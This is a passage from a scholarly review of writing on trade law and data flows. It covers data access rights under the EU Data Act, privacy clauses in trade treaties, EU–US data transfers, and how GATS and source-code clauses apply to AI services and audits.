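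Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux prefer rights of access. EU law has already made car manufacturers give independent workshops repair information for a reasonable fee. The two authors would extend this approach through compulsory licences, under which a business could demand another business's trade-secret data in return for fair payment. They leave the conditions for such a licence largely open. They reject competition law as a substitute because it applies only when a dominant firm abuses its position, and cases can take up to ten years.

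The EU has since chosen access over ownership, but in a different form. Its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives rights to users of connected products. If a farmer's tractor records data about its engine, the farmer can obtain the data free of charge and tell the manufacturer to share it with an independent repair firm. The manufacturer may charge that firm reasonable compensation, and the firm may not use the data to build a competing tractor.

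This supports much of Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux's argument, including their view that the recipient should pay. But the repair firm cannot demand the data on its own initiative. A start-up that wanted engine data from 100,000 tractors would need their users to cooperate, which brings back some of the bargaining costs that the two authors hoped to avoid. A general compulsory licence would serve the start-up better, though it would give the manufacturer more reason to fear for its trade secrets.

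The Data Act also requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with European law. EU lawmakers evidently saw a reason to restrict the flow of non-personal data, though Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux saw none. The lawmakers' reason is closer to China's concern with jurisdiction than to a concern for privacy.

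### What TRIPS protects

Companies can control data without owning it partly because they can keep it secret. Gervais (2021), in *TRIPS Meets Big Data*, shows that the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) gives them only limited help. TRIPS protects human-written computer code as a literary work. This copyright covers the code as written but not the underlying method, so a competitor can write different code that does the same thing without infringing it.

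Article 10.2, the key provision for datasets, protects a compilation only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is an intellectual creation. An editor who picks 500 poems for an anthology makes creative choices, but a company that records every reading from a million sensors does not, however much it spends. Gervais therefore thinks that most big datasets fall outside this protection, and that companies rely on trade secrecy, contracts and technical barriers instead. Given that reliance, it makes sense that Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux chose trade secrets law for their compulsory licence.

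The EU has an additional right that rewards investment in databases. Scholars disagreed about whether it covered machine-generated data, since the EU's Court of Justice had distinguished between collecting existing material and creating new data. The Data Act now excludes data from connected products, so a tractor manufacturer cannot use the database right to block the farmer's request.

A dataset that is not itself protected by copyright may still contain protected works. Someone who copies a million news articles to analyse them may infringe the rights in each article. Germany, France, Britain, Japan and the EU have created exceptions for such text and data mining, but the exceptions differ on matters such as commercial use. TRIPS allows exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the right holder's legitimate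 interests.

Gervais expects a well-defined exception for analysis to meet this test, but one that let a company put whole books online while they are still on sale would fail. Many AI systems fall between these cases. They may analyse songs or articles without republishing them and then produce new ones that compete with the originals. Gervais recognises this competition but does not work out whether it would conflict with normal exploitation, which is now probably the most important question about such exceptions.

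In the following chapter, Seuba considers how customs officers could use AI and tracking technology to find counterfeit goods. He warns that automated enforcement may conflict with due process and with the freedom of goods to pass through a country where they will not be sold.

### Market power

The book says little about how a few companies came to hold so much data. In the introduction, Burri briefly mentions the advantage of early movers such as Apple, Google, Amazon and Baidu. But no chapter deals mainly with competition law, and Thouvenin and Tamò-Larrieux discuss it only as a way to get access to data. The omission is serious because market power affects who benefits when data moves freely.

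*Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy* (Shaffer, 2021), a chapter in another collection, treats the problem as one of its main concerns. Shaffer, one of the scholars who endorsed Burri's book, argues that digital markets tend to produce "winner-takes-most" companies because a service becomes more useful as more people join it and serving another customer costs almost nothing. He doubts the common claim that e-commerce will let small firms compete on equal terms.

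Data can also help a dominant company charge each customer a different price. If someone would pay $50 for a product that sells for $30, they gain $20 by buying it. A company that can predict what the buyer would pay can charge $50 and take the whole gain. Ferracane expects freer data flows to give consumers cheaper and better services from abroad, but on Shaffer's account foreign companies could keep much of the benefit. Algorithms might also help competing companies keep prices high by reacting to each other's price changes.

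Shaffer fears that these effects will increase inequality within countries, and also between them if a few economies capture most of the new industries. He therefore sees reason to pause before concluding ambitious treaties that free data flows, at least without significant safeguards. He favours modest rules that leave room to learn and adapt. He also values differences between countries' systems, because a failure in one is then less likely to bring down the rest. His example is the 2008 financial crisis, when China's banks were less exposed than Western ones and China kept buying other countries' goods.

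This is a good argument for caution about treaties, but a weaker one for data localization. Shaffer describes how harm could arise but doesn't estimate its size, and charging different prices can also help poorer customers if it leads a company to charge them less. Keeping data at home also doesn't break up a monopoly. It may replace a foreign monopoly with a domestic one, and small firms may find the cost of local servers harder to bear than large ones do. Shaffer notes that localization offers less to small countries than to populous ones, which can give national companies privileged access to their citizens' data. He adds that small countries probably gain from free data flows but still face powerful foreign suppliers. Competition law and access rights would address that problem more directly than localization, if a small country's trade commitments leave it free to use them.

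## Privacy and artificial intelligence under trade law

Privacy laws commonly rely on anonymization, consent, and limits on how much data companies collect, but big data weakens all of these safeguards. Burri explains that companies can now rarely anonymize user data completely and irreversibly, because someone can combine several seemingly harmless datasets to work out whom a record describes. For example, anyone who knows where a passenger lives and works may be able to identify her in a list of taxi journeys without names. Consent means little if nobody can foresee how a company will later use the data, and a company that hopes to find new uses has a reason to keep everything.

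Burri counts 89 privacy provisions in 81 preferential trade agreements, and only eight of the provisions are binding. In many of the others, governments merely recognise that privacy matters or agree to share information about their laws.

Even a binding provision can require very little. Article 14.8 of the CPTPP obliges each member to have a legal framework that protects the personal information of e-commerce users, but it sets no minimum standard. Under a footnote, a member can comply with laws that only enforce the privacy promises companies choose to make, so a company that makes no promises might have no privacy obligations to its customers. The USMCA goes slightly further by naming international guidelines and listing principles such as limits on collection and use. Burri notes that these principles may exceed what American law requires, though the parties only "recognize" them.

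### The EU's privacy clause

The EU treats privacy and data protection as fundamental rights. In 2018 the European Commission settled on model clauses for trade agreements. One clause lists restrictions on data flows that the parties may not impose. Another lets each party adopt "the safeguards it deems appropriate" to protect personal data and privacy, including rules on sending data abroad. Nothing else in the agreement may affect those safeguards.

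The EU's clause and the CPTPP differ mainly in who judges a privacy law. Under the CPTPP's public policy exception, a panel decides whether the law restricts data more than its aim requires, while the EU's clause leaves that decision to the government. Mitchell and Mishra call the EU's wording a "carte blanche" and fear it would encourage disguised protectionism. A government could ban all exports of customer data to help local cloud companies and claim to be protecting privacy.

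Yakovleva and van Hoboken, in *The Algorithmic Learning Deficit*, share some of this concern. They compare the clause to the GATS exception for national security, which covers action that a state "considers necessary", and warn that giving other interests the same latitude could undermine the trading system. Even that exception has limits, however. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel interpreting the equivalent exception for goods required a plausible link between the measure and the security interest. A panel might read the privacy clause the same way, but a ban on data exports would probably pass such a lenient test.

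Mitchell and Mishra recommend the privacy article in the agreement between Peru and Australia as a compromise. But its wording is essentially the same as that of Article 14.8 of the CPTPP, and it requires less than the USMCA because it names no particular guidelines. It also does not itself protect strict privacy laws, so a government would still have to defend them under a general exception.

Irion (2021), in *Safeguarding Privacy and Other Users’ Rights in the Age of Big Data*, argues from a European perspective that trade law should leave states enough room to try new ways of protecting rights online, rather than impose a uniform version of those rights. Her argument supports something like the EU's clause, although she does not discuss it. International law declares human rights universal, but it is mostly national courts and regulators that enforce them, and they already struggle to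 do so against companies abroad. The GDPR, for instance, covers foreign companies that collect data about people in the EU, but European authorities often lack the power to enforce it against them. A trade duty to let data flow would add to this problem without creating any international body to protect people's rights.

This is a good reason to give governments discretion, but not to exempt them from all review. A panel could allow a wide range of privacy laws and still reject one that had no serious connection with privacy.

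Recent EU treaties differ in how they protect privacy measures. The agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, keeps the "deems appropriate" wording. The EU's 2021 agreement with the United Kingdom protects privacy measures only if the country's law provides ways to transfer data under generally applicable conditions. Yakovleva and van Hoboken thought this requirement arguably gave governments less freedom, but could not tell whether it was an outlier. It no longer looks like one, because the EU's later protocol with Japan and Article 25 of the WTO's E-Commerce Agreement contain a similar requirement. It rules out only complete bans on data exports, so it seems a better compromise than the Peruvian and Australian text.

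### Transfers from the EU to the United States

The GDPR's simplest route for sending data abroad is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two such arrangements with the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court held that American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

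The first court challenge to the current arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, failed in September 2025. Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought the case, has asked the Court of Justice to overturn that judgment and annul the Commission's decision (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025).

A US Supreme Court ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, gave critics of the EU–US Data Privacy Framework another argument. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may no longer be independent. The FTC enforces American companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent supervision. LawFuel's *US Supreme Court FTC Ruling Raises Fresh Threat to EU–US Data Transfers* (2026) reported renewed scrutiny of the framework's legal basis by 30 June. But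 Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that officials from both governments said in November that the ruling did not endanger the framework. Their confidence is weak evidence, since they run the framework and the EU's Court of Justice has already rejected two arrangements that the European Commission had approved.

These cases help explain the EU's caution about trade commitments. If the EU had promised the United States free data flows in a treaty like the CPTPP, it could face a trade complaint when its own court struck down a transfer arrangement for violating fundamental rights. Without such a treaty, the United States would have to base its complaint on the GATS. Burri reports that some scholars think the GDPR may already violate the EU's GATS obligations.

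### Protecting privacy with technology

Part of the conflict arises because companies usually need a copy of data to analyse it. Some newer methods let them analyse data without a copy. Gasser, a law professor at Harvard, observes that lawmakers have generally seen new technology as a threat to privacy and have either applied old rules to it or adjusted them gradually. He wants lawyers and computer scientists to design safeguards together, so that technology also helps protect privacy.

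One method he describes is secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without sharing their datasets. Hospitals in two countries could use it to count how many patients had suffered a side effect without exchanging medical records.

Differential privacy limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. An analyst adds random noise to the results, so that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. If ε is 0.1, a person's record can make a given result at most about 10.5% more likely. The US Census has used this method.

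Gasser suggests that laws should describe the level of protection they want instead of prescribing a traditional technique such as removing names. He does not apply this idea to trade disputes, but it could matter in them. A foreign company challenging a ban on data exports could argue that secure computation protects patients just as well and restricts trade less. A panel would find this claim easier to assess if the law stated how much protection was enough. These methods would not help much when a service has to know who its customer is, as an online doctor or bank does.

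### Learning from data

Yakovleva and van Hoboken doubt that privacy should be the main concern. The phrase "algorithmic learning deficit", which appears only in their title and is never defined, seems to refer to a gap between how trade policy treats data and how it treats the knowledge that companies extract from it. The United States and the EU both argue that data should move freely unless an exception applies, yet both want treaties to protect source code and algorithms. Most of the economic value lies in what companies learn from data, so Yakovleva and van Hoboken say that focusing on the data itself "misses the point".

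Suppose a foreign ride-hailing company uses millions of trips in a city to train a system that predicts demand. A passenger may be able to make the company delete her own trips. But privacy law gives the city no share of the system's earnings, and no remedy if the system serves poorer districts badly. The trained system may also contain only general patterns that no longer count as personal data. Yakovleva and van Hoboken therefore think that privacy rules, which give individuals rights over personal data, cannot solve the problem alone.

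They add that keeping the trip data in the country may not solve the problem either, because a country with plenty of data may still lack the skills and computers to learn from it. They cite United Nations figures from 2019 showing that the United States and China accounted for 90% of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms, and the EU for 3.6%. One option they discuss is a data trust, which would manage access to people's data and could pay those people part of the proceeds, but they concede that nobody has settled how the trust would divide the money.

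Yakovleva and van Hoboken also want the EU to consider cybersecurity, digital sovereignty and its partners' economic development when it negotiates on data. Because the EU's clause protects privacy more generously than other aims, governments have an incentive to present those aims as privacy concerns. Recognising the other aims openly would reduce that incentive, but it would also give governments more grounds for restricting data.

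### Volvo's kangaroos and "locally responsible" AI

Chander examines what happens when companies sell AI across borders. A system may work well where its developers trained it and badly elsewhere. Volvo's system for detecting large animals at first failed to recognise kangaroos because of the way they jump, so the company began training it on film of kangaroos near roads. Chander expects more mistakes of this kind, because companies want to launch their products quickly and sell them in as many countries as possible. Individual users cannot collect enough data to check how well the systems work.

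He concludes that governments should insist on "locally responsible AI". He doesn't define the term precisely, but his examples include both obeying local law and working reliably in local conditions. The EU has since included a similar idea in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act requires the data used to train high-risk systems to take account of the geographical setting where people will use those systems, although its rules on high-risk systems apply from a later date.

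A requirement like this is easier to defend if it applies equally to domestic companies. Chander warns that even a neutral-looking rule can disadvantage foreign companies, for instance if it covers only companies above a certain size and every domestic company is smaller.

One objection to applying trade law to AI is that the WTO agreements and members' schedules never mention AI, so no government agreed to open its market to it. Chander answers by citing the ruling in *China–Audiovisual Products* and the scope of the GATS, which covers measures affecting trade in services whatever technology the supplier uses. He also notes that at least 77 countries have promised to liberalize data processing services.

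The other objection is that AI is only a method of producing a service, while trade law should be concerned with the result. This resembles an old dispute over whether an importing country may consider how foreign producers made their goods. Chander answers that governments often regulate how people provide services because the quality of the result is hard to see. A client may be unable to tell from a set of accounts whether the accountant followed the proper procedures, which is one reason to license accountants.

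### The AI diagnostician

In Chander's first hypothetical, a country forbids unlicensed medical diagnosis and has no way to license an AI. A foreign company wants to offer a smartphone app that assesses whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The country has made GATS commitments on data processing but none on medical services.

The company would like to rely on the data processing commitment because its app processes data. But medical diagnosis describes the service more specifically, and a WTO panel's alternative approach, which looks at the integrated service as a whole, gives the same answer. Chander concludes that the company could probably claim rights only for data processing, not for the diagnosis itself, so the ban would stand.

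If the country had committed to opening its market for medical diagnosis, the company would be in a much better position. Chander argues that the commitment would also cover the data processing needed for a diagnosis, so the government could not make a foreign provider use domestic AI. The government could still argue that its licensing rule was a qualification requirement, not a quota. That defence would be reasonable if an AI had some way to qualify for a licence, but here it has none.

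### The ban on automated insurance decisions

The second case concerns a country that bans insurers from using AI to decide on coverage. Domestic insurers make little use of AI and foreign ones use it heavily, so the ban mainly affects foreign companies. The country has promised market access and national treatment to foreign insurers with a local branch.

The foreign insurers' government might argue that a ban is a quota of zero, which would breach the market access commitment. Chander treats this as a possible claim, but it seems weak here because the insurers can still sell as many policies as they like, as long as people make the decisions.

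The national treatment claim looks stronger. It depends partly on whether insurance with AI decisions is "like" insurance without them. The Appellate Body assesses likeness by asking whether the services compete, and these probably do, because many customers choose insurance for its price and coverage and know little about who handles their claims. The complaining government would still have to show that the ban gave domestic insurers a competitive advantage.

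If the challenge succeeded, the country could defend the ban as necessary to protect public order or public morals. For public order, the GATS requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. For public morals, the country could argue that leaving such an important decision to a machine offends human dignity. The other side could reply that a milder measure was available. Chander gives the example of Germany, which allows automated insurance decisions but requires companies to offer human review of any negative decision.

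If an insurer decides 10,000 cases a year and rejects 800, the German rule would require staff to review at most 800, whereas the ban would require them to decide all 10,000. Human review would be much cheaper and probably good enough if the country's aim was to correct mistakes. It would be less satisfactory if the country objected to automated decisions as such, because a machine would still make the initial decision in every case. Much would depend on how convincingly the country could show that dignity was its real aim, which would be hard to do if it let banks use AI to refuse loans.

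### Source code clauses and AI audits

Some treaties limit a government's power to demand the code of an AI system it wants to check. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP prevents a member from demanding the source code of software owned by another member's companies as a condition of importing, selling or using that software. The article covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Burri explains that the rule is a response to software companies' fears of losing their intellectual property or having their security compromised.

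Article 19.16 of the USMCA extends this protection to algorithms expressed in source code and does not limit it to mass-market software. However, regulators and courts may require a company to hand over source code or algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, if they guard against unauthorised disclosure.

Mitchell and Mishra consider this exception a good model for the WTO because it would let officials check whether an algorithm discriminates or a service is insecure. They point out that it does not specify whether a government may then order the company to change its code. The older CPTPP is clearer on this point because it expressly allows members to require changes that make software comply with the law.

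Many audits would not conflict with either treaty because they would not require access to code. To test a credit-scoring system, for example, a regulator could submit 10,000 pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's sex and compare the approval rates. If women received fewer approvals, the regulator could open an investigation and use the USMCA's exception to find out why.

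A law that made every developer submit its code before selling an AI system would be harder to reconcile with the USMCA. A company could object that a general licensing requirement is not a "specific" examination, and the government could reply that it examines each system separately. The exception also mentions only regulators and courts, so a law that gave independent researchers direct access to code could violate the treaty. This gap matters because governments may not have enough experts to inspect complex systems themselves.

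The EU's AI Act is more cautious. It lets authorities obtain the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess compliance and testing and documentation have proved insufficient. A USMCA member that copied this rule would have a good chance of satisfying the exception. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom also has a source code clause, which lets regulators demand code to protect users' safety online. But if a certification procedure required code, the government would have to justify the requirement under the treaty's general exceptions.

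Supporters of source code clauses are right to worry that a government could demand a company's code to pass it to a domestic competitor. Opponents can reply, much as the United States did at the WTO in 2023, that governments need room to decide how to regulate AI. The E-Commerce Agreement has no source code clause. A clause could meet both concerns by banning forced transfers to competitors while letting regulators and auditors they appoint examine code before or after a product goes on sale.

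Source code may also matter less for AI than these clauses imply. A machine-learning system stores what it has learned mainly in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the code that runs it may reveal little about how it will behave. It is unclear whether a tribunal would treat those parameters as source code or as an algorithm expressed in it. If it did not, the source code clauses would not stop governments from demanding the parameters, the most valuable part of companies' systems.
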